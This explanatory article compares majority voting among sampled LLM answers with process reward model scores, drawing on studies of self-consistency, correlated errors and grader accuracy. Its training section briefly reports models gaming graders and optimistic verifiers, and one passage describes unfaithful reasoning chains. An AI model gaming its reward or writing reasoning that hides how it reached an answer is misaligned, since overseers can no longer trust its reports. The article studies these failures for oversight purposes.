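# Which signal to trust when sampled answers agree but their reasoning is judged faulty

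## What are the two signals, and how can they point to different answers?

A large language model usually draws each piece of text at random from the likely continuations, so someone who asks it the same question eight times may get eight different solutions that end in two or three different answers. An overseer, the person or system that accepts or rejects the model's output, then needs a way to choose among the answers.

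An overseer who does not know the right answer can still use two signals. One is agreement, the share of samples that end in the most common answer. The other is a second model's score for the correctness of the steps in each solution. The choice is hard when these signals conflict, with the steps behind the most common answer scoring badly and those behind a rarer answer scoring well.

### Counting answers

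Models do better on multi-step problems when they write out intermediate steps before answering, a practice called chain-of-thought prompting. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a car park holds three cars and two more arrive. The model writes that there were three cars, that two more came, and that 3 + 2 = 5, before answering 5. A chain is one sampled response that includes both the steps and the final answer.

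Earlier methods generated a single chain of reasoning by always choosing the most likely next piece of text. Wang and colleagues instead sampled 40 chains per question and returned the most frequent final answer, ignoring the reasoning. They named this method self-consistency, but it is also called majority vote, even though the winning answer may have less than half the votes. It raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

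The method rests on the hypothesis that correct chains of reasoning can differ but reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different wrong answers. The vote is reliable only to the extent that this holds. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each chain by the probability the model gave it, adjusted for length. This scored 74.1%, practically the same as the plain count, because the model assigned about the same probability to good and bad chains, which left room for a separate judge to tell them apart.

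The vote also needs answers that can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. For proofs or essays, someone must first define what it means for two of them to agree.

### Grading the steps

Researchers can train a judge of solutions in two ways. Outcome grading labels a whole solution by its final answer, which takes almost no work when an answer key exists. Process grading labels the individual steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two, on GSM8K, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Human annotators created the process labels by marking the first step with a major mistake. Every step before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. A model trained on such labels, called a process reward model (PRM), gives a probability after each step of a new solution that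 the steps so far are correct.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI applied the idea at a much larger scale, with 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems. They also pointed out the weakness of outcome labels, which give a passing mark to a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. The judge then learns from that mark.

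Human labels are expensive, so a cheaper method has a model finish the solution several times from a given step and labels the step correct if any attempt reaches the known answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that these Monte Carlo labels measure the chance of success from that step onward, rather than whether the step itself is correct. A capable model can recover from a bad step, which is then labeled correct. Another option is to prompt a general language model to check each step, without special training. The term "process grader" covers all of these.

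A process grader can score only the text it is given. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude 5 and later models omit the thinking text by default, and developers can opt in to a summary. A grader outside the company may therefore be scoring only a summary of the reasoning.

### From step scores to a chain score

Ranking whole solutions requires combining each chain's step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if each score is treated as the chance that its step is correct given the steps before it. Other common choices are the minimum (a chain is as good as its weakest step), the last step's score, the average, and the geometric mean, which removes the effect of length from the product. *Grounding the Score* (2026) lists other options, including the share of steps with a positive score and how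 far a chain gets before its first bad step.

Two invented six-step chains illustrate why the choice matters. In the first, the grader gives every step 0.82, which indicates mild doubt. In the second, it gives the third step 0.31 and the other five 0.99.

| Chain score | Mild doubt throughout | One bad step |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Geometric mean | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Minimum | 0.82 | 0.31 |
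| Average | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Last step | 0.82 | 0.99 |

The chains nearly tie when ranked by the product of their step scores. The evenly doubtful chain wins easily when they are ranked by their lowest step score, but loses when they are ranked by their last. An overseer who is told only that a chain "scored 0.30" cannot tell whether the grader found a definite error or scored many steps as somewhat doubtful.

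The rule for combining step scores can make little difference to accuracy, but it often changes which chain is selected. When Lightman and colleagues picked the top chain out of 1,860 per problem, the product gave 78.2% correct answers and the minimum 77.6%, though they noted that the product slightly penalises longer solutions. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, took 500 competition problems with 32 chains each and kept one grader's step scores fixed. Product and geometric mean picked different chains on 216 of the problems, and on 149 of those both picks had the right answer. Zhang and colleagues say the rule should suit the grader. The product and the minimum worked better for graders whose labels came from people or a judging model. The last step's score worked better for graders with Monte Carlo labels, where each score is already a forecast for the whole solution.

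There are two obvious ways to use chain scores to choose an answer. Best-of-N returns the answer of the highest-scoring chain among N samples. A weighted vote adds up the scores of the chains that reach each answer and returns the answer with the largest total. A raw-score weighted vote uses the grader's scores unchanged.

### Eight chains, two answers

Suppose a model answers one question eight times. Six chains end in answer A and two in answer B, and a process grader scores the chains as follows.

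| Answer | Chain scores | Votes | Highest score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.30, 0.25, 0.35, 0.30, 0.30 | 6 | 0.35 | 1.80 |
| B | 0.90, 0.85 | 2 | 0.90 | 1.75 |

The majority vote returns A, with 75% agreement. Best-of-N returns B, since even the worst B chain scores more than twice as high as the best A chain. The raw-score weighted vote returns A by 1.80 to 1.75, a margin too small to mean much, because B would have won if the grader had given one of the A chains 0.24 instead of 0.30. A's total is also the sum of six scores that each, taken at face value, mean the chain is more likely flawed than sound. Deciding whether adding raw scores is a sensible way to weigh such evidence requires some probability theory.

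This set-up is common. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses it on logical reasoning problems, with eight chains per problem, each scored by its weakest step. On average, the grader's picks were more accurate than the majority vote of the eight chains, but well below an oracle's picks.

Researchers also disagree on which rule to prefer. Uesato and colleagues found that the weighted vote cut final-answer errors by about one percentage point compared with taking the top-scoring chain. *SCAN* (2025) also reports better answers from votes weighted by step scores than from picking the chain whose lowest step score was highest. Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable gain from a weighted vote over using their grader alone.

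AI companies have used both signals. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which presented the o1 model in 2024, reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a hard American school mathematics exam with one sample per problem, 83% with consensus among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function re-ranked 1,000 samples. Because the last two figures use different numbers of samples, the gap between them does not measure how much the scoring function helped. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* quotes Anthropic on the same choice between taking the most common answer and having another model or a learned scoring function pick one.

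### Right answers and valid reasoning

A chain's answer can be right or wrong, and its reasoning can be valid or flawed, which gives four combinations. A single invalid step makes the reasoning flawed. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, and then labelled all 237 solutions. The table shows their counts.

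| | Reasoning valid | Reasoning flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer right | Sound solution (130) | Right answer from faulty working (24) |
| Answer wrong | Sound working, wrong answer (0) | Failed solution (83) |

The cell for valid reasoning with a wrong answer is empty because a model that understands the question and makes only valid steps must reach the right answer. A solution can land there only because of how its reasoning or answer is labelled. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that derives the answer correctly and then copies down the wrong multiple-choice option. Anyone who counts the copying as a step will call the reasoning flawed. A faulty answer key can also put a solution in this cell by marking a right answer wrong, and Yeadon and colleagues judged the official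 answer wrong or physically defective for 16 of the 99 questions they examined closely.

Outside mathematics, the line between valid and flawed reasoning is less sharp. *PertReason* (2026) uses the same four-way table for predictions of how cells respond to a disturbance. Reasoning passes if it forms a connected causal path and recovers at least half of the links in a reference mechanism, so an explanation can pass with several links missing.

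A vote uses only final answers. It bears on the rows of the table only indirectly, because it measures which answer is most common, without a key to show which is right. It can't separate the columns, because six lucky chains and six sound ones produce the same tally. A process grader's score concerns the columns. Even a perfect grader would mark down the 24 solutions with right answers and faulty working, along with the 83 failures. Strictly, then, a low chain score is a judgment of the working, and using it as evidence against the answer requires a further inference.

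### What could lie behind the split

An arithmetic exercise shows why the overseer can't tell from the scores alone whether the majority answer is right. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), a study of AI tutors, describes students who work out (−8) − (−5) by reasoning that 8 minus 5 is 3 and "it's negative", so the answer is −3. This faulty rule gives the right answer here, but it also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3. If six chains all used this rule, they would agree with one another on both questions and a good grader would mark them down on both, but their answer would be right only on the first.

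So A may be right even if its steps are flawed, because a flaw doesn't always affect the conclusion. In the physics study, one model had to count the eigenvalues (energy-like values) below 14. It wrongly claimed that two of them were identical. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so its count was still right.

A may instead be a shared wrong answer that the grader correctly rates poorly, and B the right answer that the model reaches only occasionally. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) separates questions on which most samples give the right answer from those on which only a minority do. When the right answer is in the minority, the vote does no better than picking a sample at random.

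The grader may also be mistaken. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) lists error rates for several graders on the same test. Qwen-PRM-7B recognised 95% of the correct steps but only 31% of the incorrect ones. A grader like that could easily give two polished but wrong B chains scores of 0.90 and 0.85. GenPRM-7B caught 74% of the incorrect steps but passed barely half of the correct ones, so a grader like it could score six sound A chains around 0.30.

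These possibilities are not fully independent. If the question has one right answer and a miscopied answer counts as a bad step, then whenever A is right, both B chains must contain an error and the grader has overrated them. The grader can be right about all eight chains only if A is wrong, though A and B could also both be wrong. An overseer who accepts A and also agrees with the grader that the reasoning for A is bad must therefore accept that the same grader overrated both chains for B.

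It is also possible that the written steps did not produce the answer. A model might recall the answer to a familiar problem, or reach it in some way the text does not show, and then write steps that lead up to it. Such a chain is called unfaithful. Its steps may be valid or full of mistakes, but either way the grader is scoring a text that had little to do with how the model arrived at A.

Shukla and colleagues propose that a monitoring system flag high agreement combined with low step validity as a suspected silent failure. The design has no results yet, and a flag would not establish which of the explanations applies.

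### Choosing, certifying, rewarding

How the overseer should interpret the split also depends on what they are deciding. If the task is to choose an answer, the reasoning matters only as evidence of whether the answer is right, so faulty steps do no harm if A is correct.

Certifying the reasoning is a stricter standard than accepting the answer. Uesato and colleagues consider a student who needs to see correct steps, and they note that solutions with wrong answers are easy to filter out, while right answers with wrong steps are much harder to catch. A vote for A does not directly help here, because it supports an answer rather than a particular chain. Their majority-vote procedure shows a random chain from those that gave the winning answer, and their weighted vote shows the highest-scoring chain from the same group. In the example, that chain would have a score of 0.35. An overseer could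 reasonably accept A but refuse to certify any of the six solutions that reached it.

Rewarding the model in training differs from both because the reward changes what the model writes next time. The best model that Uesato and colleagues trained on final answers alone still had a reasoning error in 12.4% of its solutions with right answers, compared with 3.8% for a model that learned from human-written solutions and a process grader's rewards. But *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on a grader's scores can exploit quirks of the grader without reasoning any better.

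The kind of error a verifier makes also matters. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a set of small experiments on rule-based access decisions, the model in training learned to exploit verifiers that erred towards approval, while verifiers that erred towards rejection only diluted the training. A verifier's selection errors predicted which of these would happen, but how often its rewards were accurate did not. In the eight-chain example, rewarding the majority answer would reinforce six solutions that may be unsound, while rewarding high chain scores would reinforce two that may only be persuasive.

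## When is agreement among samples evidence that the answer is right?

Six of the eight chains in the example gave answer A, and most people would count that in A's favour. The oldest mathematical argument for doing so is about juries, and samples from a language model only partly meet its conditions.

### Condorcet's jury

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces a family of results to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem concerns a jury that chooses between two verdicts by majority vote. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its assumptions: the jurors are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, each picks exactly one verdict, and nobody's vote depends on anyone else's. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right than a single juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury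 grows.

Accuracy can improve slowly as votes are added. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority of a seven-person jury is right 71% of the time. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) applies the same calculation to a language model that is right 60% of the time, and finds that a majority vote takes 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy.

If jurors are wrong more often than they are right, adding jurors makes the majority less likely to be right. When each juror is right only 40% of the time, the majority of a seven-person jury is right 29% of the time, and the majority of a very large jury is almost certain to be wrong. Goodin points out that if voters in an election split 60 to 40, their average competence must be either 0.60 or 0.40, and we can't tell which from the split. The overseer has the same problem. If the only answers are A and B and one of them is right,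 a 6–2 split suggests that the model gets this question right either about three-quarters of the time or about one-quarter of the time. To tell which, the overseer needs other information, such as how often the model's most common answer is right on similar questions.

### More than two answers

Most questions have more than two possible answers, so the right answer can win a vote without a majority, as long as it is the most common. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% evenly over ten wrong answers. Each sample is probably wrong, but each wrong answer gets only 7%, so a vote over enough samples will almost certainly find the right one. If one wrong answer gets 35% instead, the vote will almost certainly fail, even though the model is just as accurate per sample.

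Bay and Yearick (2026) prove a general result in *When More Sampling Hurts*, that as the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the answer the model is most likely to give. The vote's accuracy on a benchmark therefore levels off at the share of questions where that answer is right.

They also measured this on 256 samples per problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. The vote reached 45% by about 64 samples and then barely changed. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so over half of the vote's successes came on problems the model usually got wrong, but with scattered wrong answers. The right answer appeared at least once among the samples for 88% of the problems.

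More samples, then, make the overseer surer of what the model's favourite answer is. They can't show that the favourite is true.

### What seven samples are worth

Condorcet's other big assumption is that jurors vote independently. Jurors who have all read the same misleading newspaper will make the same mistake, and adding more of them won't fix it.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this, because people in one household tend to give similar answers. Suppose each of n samples is right with probability s, and the correctness of any two samples has correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The variance of the number of right samples has n terms of size s(1 − s), one per sample, plus n(n − 1) covariance terms of size ρs(1 − s), one per ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the fraction that is right:

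s(1 − s)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Independent samples would give just s(1 − s)/n. So n correlated samples measure the success rate only as precisely as this smaller number of independent ones:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, measured ρ = 0.66 for groups of seven samples from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini on 190 of the harder MATH-500 problems. At that value, seven samples count as 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.66), or about 1.4 independent samples. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, or about 1.5, so a thousand samples would count for hardly more than seven.

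Voting did not improve accuracy. A single call was right 64.1% of the time, and a vote of 17 samples 63.9%. But on programming tasks with a different model, Shu found that a vote of 25 samples gained 5.5 points.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which draws on a mathematics competition for AI systems, applies the same formula at ρ = 0.3, where eight attempts count as 2.6. The paper reports that it didn't help to give each attempt a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, in the hope that the errors would differ.

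The samples are correlated because they answer the same question, not because they influence one another. When Bay and Yearick compared repeated sessions on the same problem, the correlation was about 0.0007. It rose to 0.40 when they pooled problems, because problems vary in how hard they are for the model.

In an extreme case, a model gives the right answer every time on 64% of questions and repeats a single wrong answer on each of the others. Seven samples will then always agree, and their answer will be right 64% of the time, the same as with one sample. An overseer who can't tell the two kinds of question apart learns nothing from the other six samples.

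Bay and Yearick say that the formula concerns estimating accuracy and doesn't determine which answer wins a vote. "1.4 votes" is therefore a measure of redundancy, and it would be a mistake to plug it into Condorcet's theorem. The formula also treats all wrong answers alike, while the result of a vote among many answers depends on whether the wrong ones are spread out or concentrated on a few.

### Do wrong answers scatter?

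Many recent models produce a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how this affects their mistakes. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two usually differ in size and training as well. Alibaba's Qwen3 models avoid this problem because users can switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights (the model's learned parameters).

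Althoubi used two sizes of Qwen3, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, each in both modes, and added four other open models for comparison. Every model answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times, which makes 74,944 samples. For each problem with at least two wrong samples, Althoubi computed a collision index, the probability that two wrong samples drawn at random give the same answer:

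C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong samples, nₐ is the number that give wrong answer a, and the sum runs over all wrong answers. If six samples are wrong, and four share an answer while the other two each give an answer no other sample gives, C = (4 × 3) / (6 × 5) = 0.4. If all six share an answer, C = 1, as with the six A chains in the eight-chain example if B is right.

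| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (competition maths) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition maths) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, 4 options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects, 10 options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

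The index rose in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.13. On the open-ended maths problems, reasoning also reduced the number of distinct answers, for example from 522 to 339 for the smaller model on MATH-500. On the multiple-choice sets, where both modes had the same options, wrong samples still gave the same answer more often with reasoning.

If the switch had no effect, the chance of ten increases out of ten would be about one in a thousand. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the ten comparisons come from only two pairs of models, and four of the differences were small enough to be noise. More seriously, reasoning models make fewer mistakes, so their mistakes come from harder problems, where errors might cluster anyway. Althoubi checked this by keeping only the problems where both modes made at least two errors. One comparison had too few problems left,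 but the other nine still showed increases.

So when a reasoning model is wrong, its samples are more likely to agree on the same wrong answer. Voting didn't suffer overall, because reasoning also left fewer problems where this can matter, and the two effects roughly cancelled. When most samples are right, the vote is nearly always right too, so agreement among wrong samples can matter only when fewer than half the samples are right. Such problems made up 37% of the total on average with reasoning off and 14% with it on, and their share fell in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, voting removed about a quarter of the single-sample errors in both the reasoning and the non-reasoning models.

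That smaller set shows signs of the expected damage. When at least one sample was right but fewer than half were, the vote gave the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the other models. Althoubi treats this difference as only suggestive, because reasoning models produced too few such problems to confirm it.

Althoubi tested whether the vote improves when more confident samples count for more, using seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks. The weights came from signals such as the probability the model gave its answer, the length of the response and the number of hedging words like "maybe". None of the 280 combinations significantly beat the plain vote after correction for the number of tests. Even before correction, only five looked significant, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance. The main reason is that the weighted and plain votes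 picked the same answer 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, one signal, the probability of the answer, was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off but with wrong answers when it was on. All of these signals come from the model's own output, so the result doesn't show that weights from a separate process grader would also fail.

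### How often is high agreement wrong?

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports that answers with high agreement were often wrong on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question from three sizes of OpenAI's gpt-4.1, for 265,000 samples in total across AIME and GPQA questions. The largest model, gpt-4.1 itself, reached an agreement of at least 0.8 on 77% of the GPQA entries, but its majority answer was wrong on 48% of those.

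The same model's majority answer was wrong on 52% of *all* the GPQA entries, so strong agreement was only slight evidence that an answer was right. The participants asked gpt-4.1 for answers without prompting it to reason step by step, so these samples aren't quite the chains that a process grader would read. When they did prompt the smaller gpt-4.1-mini to reason, its high-agreement answers were wrong only 28% of the time.

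Some of the agreement depended more on the order of the options than on the science. Ding shuffled the options in 48 of the GPQA questions and asked them again. A model that agrees on an answer's content should still choose that content when its letter changes. But gpt-4.1-mini's majority choice had the same content in every ordering on only 35% of the questions, and gpt-4.1's on 56%. Both models also avoided option D regardless of its content. After shuffling, gpt-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, though the margins of error overlap because there were so few questions.

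The data have weaknesses. The participants wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and didn't record which version of each model they used. A minority of the GPQA questions seem to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer key, which makes some right answers look like confident errors. Ding reran 48 questions with recorded versions and again found that gpt-4.1's samples agreed with each other more than gpt-4.1-mini's did, but gpt-4.1 was no more accurate. A small test of Anthropic's models had a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7's samples agreed most, but its high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time, compared with 20% for the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6.

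Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on the same benchmark with 64 samples per question. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, even though it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

Both can be true because a vote exaggerates whatever the model already prefers. If 30% of samples are right and 45% share one wrong answer, a single sample has a 30% chance of being right, but a vote among 64 samples has very little chance. On a question where the right answer leads with 40%, the vote raises the chance from 40% to nearly 100%. Voting can therefore do modest harm on many questions, help a lot on fewer, and still produce a small net gain. An overseer who has to answer every question should still vote. Someone who could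 tell which questions to vote on would do much better, but Bahuguna found no rule based on agreement that improved on always voting. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) also found in *When Self-Consistency Hurts* that an ideal rule would beat always voting in all 12 of their tests on small models, but their rule had to know the answers.

The table compares the majority answer's accuracy on all GPQA questions with its accuracy on questions where agreement was high. High agreement means at least 0.8 in Ding's data and at least 0.75 in Bahuguna's.

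| Model | Source | Right, all questions | Right, high agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | Ding | 40% | 50% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | Ding | 52% | 64% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, prompted to reason | Ding | 58% | 72% |
| gpt-4.1 | Ding | 48% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bahuguna | 37% | 53% |
| Llama-3-8B | Bahuguna | 31% | 29% |

Four of the six models were 10 to 16 points more accurate when agreement among their samples was high, while gpt-4.1 gained almost no accuracy. Llama was less accurate when agreement was high, though it was barely better than guessing overall.

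In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) give some reason to doubt that better models will fix this. They asked Qwen and Llama models of nine sizes short trivia and science questions, and counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 random samples and the model's default answer had the same wrong meaning. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors.

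Tan and colleagues also report that error detectors based on consistency did about as well as guessing, or worse, on these errors. They had selected the errors for perfect agreement, so no measure of agreement could have picked them out. The more informative result is that other detectors also got worse, including ones trained on the model's internal activity. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, a detector of this last kind ranked a random error as more suspicious than a random right answer 92% of the time when the errors were inconsistent, and 79% of the time when they were self-consistent.

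### The case for still counting votes

Agreement is still some evidence that an answer is right. Ding compared agreement with correctness in twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark and found positive correlations in all of them, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. All twelve remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Stopping as soon as the samples reached a consensus also used 60% fewer samples with no loss of accuracy.

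Althoubi's results support the same conclusion. Agreement was the best single signal of whether an answer was right, and a combination of six signals did no better on benchmarks it hadn't been fitted to. Agreement can correlate with correctness even when many unanimous answers are wrong, so it can be useful for ranking answers and still be a poor guide to how likely any one of them is to be right.

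The kind of question also matters a lot. In each of Ding's six comparisons, agreement tracked correctness more closely on AIME, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, than on GPQA, where it is one of four options. This is expected because two wrong answers picked at random on GPQA match a third of the time, and GPQA's writers designed the wrong options to be tempting.

An overseer who wants to know how often answers with 75% agreement are right should measure it with the same model on similar questions with known answers. Whether to answer only when agreement is high also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Agreement between different models can also mislead, since Ding found that GPT and Claude models often shared the same wrong answer.

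### Does the answer survive a second ending?

A vote checks whether separate attempts reach the same answer. Another check is how firmly a single chain of reasoning leads to its answer, but the model's confidence in its final letter is useless for measuring this. Bahuguna found that even Qwen samples that disagreed with the majority typically favoured their own answer by odds of hundreds of millions to one. The preceding text seems to determine the answer before the model writes the letter.

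Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut each chain off after three-quarters of its length, have the model write a new ending, and check whether it reaches the same answer. If the A chains in the eight-chain example mostly ended in A again while the B chains often changed their answer, A would look more likely to be right than its six votes alone suggest.

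The experiment covered five reasoning models on four maths and science benchmarks, using problems where each model had produced both right and wrong answers. Right answers came back more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on olympiad-level science problems, right answers came back 66% of the time and wrong ones 22%. The gap was sometimes small, as with one of Nvidia's models on the same problems, where the rates were 45% and 37.5%.

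These rates can be used to weight the vote. An answer that appears in both endings counts fully, and one that appears in only one counts for half or less. Iwase and colleagues prove that with only two possible answers and many samples, the right answer wins if its share of the samples exceeds r_W / (r_C + r_W), where r_C and r_W are the rates at which right and wrong answers come back. With the GPT-OSS-120B figures, that is 22 / (66 + 22), or about 25%, whereas a plain vote would need more than 50%. Real problems have more than two answers, and the rates are averages that won't hold on every problem, so 25% is only a rough guide. In practice, the weighted vote matched the best accuracy of plain voting with a median of 4.6 times less generated text.

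Part of the effect may come from the answer's popularity, because a popular answer is likely to come back whenever the ending is resampled. But Iwase and colleagues report that the test still separates right answers from wrong ones on many problems where the right answer is in the minority. The test can also miss a mistake in the first three-quarters of the chain, because every new ending builds on that mistake. A chain that misreads the question in its opening line could therefore pass easily, though a process grader that reads the steps could in principle catch the error.

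### When the majority answer becomes the reward

Some researchers go further and use agreement among samples to train models. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which dates from 2025, the model answers a question many times and the most common answer serves as the answer key, so nobody has to know the right answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that samples matching the most common answer earn a reward and the rest don't, and training then makes rewarded responses more likely.

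On average, this works surprisingly well. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) tested it on 42 combinations of model and benchmark, and accuracy rose by an average of 20.4 points over the untrained models. The paper's own method, which can sometimes let a correct minority answer beat a larger wrong group, gained 21.7 points.

When the majority is wrong, the popular wrong answer earns the reward, so the model gives it more often and it wins the next vote by a larger margin. If B were right in the eight-chain example, all eight rewards would be wrong. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes the training as a race between the leading answers in which the winner is locked in early.

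Most rewards can be accurate even while training pushes the model towards a wrong answer. Suppose eight samples are all wrong, and three of them share an answer. Those three are wrongly rewarded, but the other five correctly get nothing, so five of the eight rewards are accurate. *TRUER* (2026) found this pattern in a training run of a small maths model on MATH-500. Rewards for wrong answers made up 82% of all reward errors near the end of the run, and longer training did not consistently make the rewards more accurate.

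Researchers have proposed several repairs. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses external tools to check samples before the vote. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases the reward on the full distribution of answers, because a majority vote discards every answer except the most common one. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes most repairs for treating a wrong majority as a fixed property of a question, when it can also develop during training.

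Training a model on the vote among its own samples should also make agreement less useful as evidence afterwards. This training rewards the model for matching its other samples, so it learns to agree with itself on the questions it gets wrong as well as on those it gets right. An overseer who had measured, before the training, how often answers with 75% agreement were correct would have to measure it again.

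## How far can a process grader's distrust be believed?

The six chains for answer A each scored about 0.30. That score could reflect a mistake in the reasoning or only a hard problem, depending on how the grader was trained.

### What a grader learns to predict

A grader's training labels come from people, a judging model or Monte Carlo continuation. People and judging models assess the step itself. Monte Carlo labels depend on whether a model that continues from the step reaches the right answer, so a grader trained on them learns to predict that outcome.

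Judging a step by whether continuations from it reach the right answer can mislabel it, because a capable model may recover from a bad step and a model may also fail after a good one. Zhang and colleagues marked a step wrong if none of eight continuations reached the right answer. On a problem so hard that each continuation from a valid step has only a 10% chance of success, all eight would fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and the valid step would be marked wrong.

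A forecaster's low score can still help with choosing an answer, since the overseer wants to know the chance that the answer is right. It is much less useful for certifying reasoning, because a valid step on a hard problem can score as low as an invalid one.

### How often do graders find the mistake?

*PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of how reliably graders judge reasoning. It contains 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to maths problems ranging from the grade-school GSM8K set to the olympiad-level Omni-MATH. For each solution, the grader must name the first wrong step or conclude that every step is correct.

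Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics made the answer key using the reference solutions. A solution stayed in the test only if three of at most five experts agreed on it, and about 30% did not. The test therefore leaves out many of the hardest cases to judge. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that stayed in, the first three experts all agreed only 48% of the time, so some of the graders' "errors" may be points on which experts would also disagree.

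The table gives results for the easiest and hardest sets. Zhang and colleagues trained the two Qwen2.5-Math-PRM graders only on solutions where a judging model and Monte Carlo continuation agreed on where the error was. GPT-4o and o1-mini are general-purpose OpenAI models prompted to check the steps.

| Grader | GSM8K: first error located | GSM8K: sound solution accepted | Omni-MATH: first error located | Omni-MATH: sound solution accepted |
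|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B (Monte Carlo labels) | 32% | 92% | 14% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K (human labels) | 53% | 95% | 30% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 72% | 96% | 55% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 79% | 98% | 65% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 91% | 45% | 66% |
| o1-mini | 89% | 98% | 75% | 92% |

In the "first error located" columns, a grader succeeds only if it flags the exact step where the first mistake occurs. If the mistake is in step 4 and the grader flags step 5, the result counts as a failure, even though the grader correctly judged the solution flawed. An overseer who only wants to know whether a solution is flawed should therefore treat these figures as lower limits on how often the grader flags flawed solutions.

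The other columns don't have this complication. GPT-4o reported mistakes in about a third of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions, and o1-mini did so in 8%. Almost every grader in the table rejected error-free solutions more often on the harder set, where an overseer most needs a grader.

Zhang and colleagues used ProcessBench to compare the three kinds of label. They trained one grader on 860,000 solutions with Monte Carlo labels, another on the same solutions with labels from a judging model, and a third on 264,000 examples with human labels. A grader's F1 score on ProcessBench is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so it is low if either accuracy is low. The grader trained on human labels had an average F1 of 56.5, compared with 46.5 for the judge's labels and 40.1 for the Monte Carlo labels, even though the human set was less than a third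 of the size.

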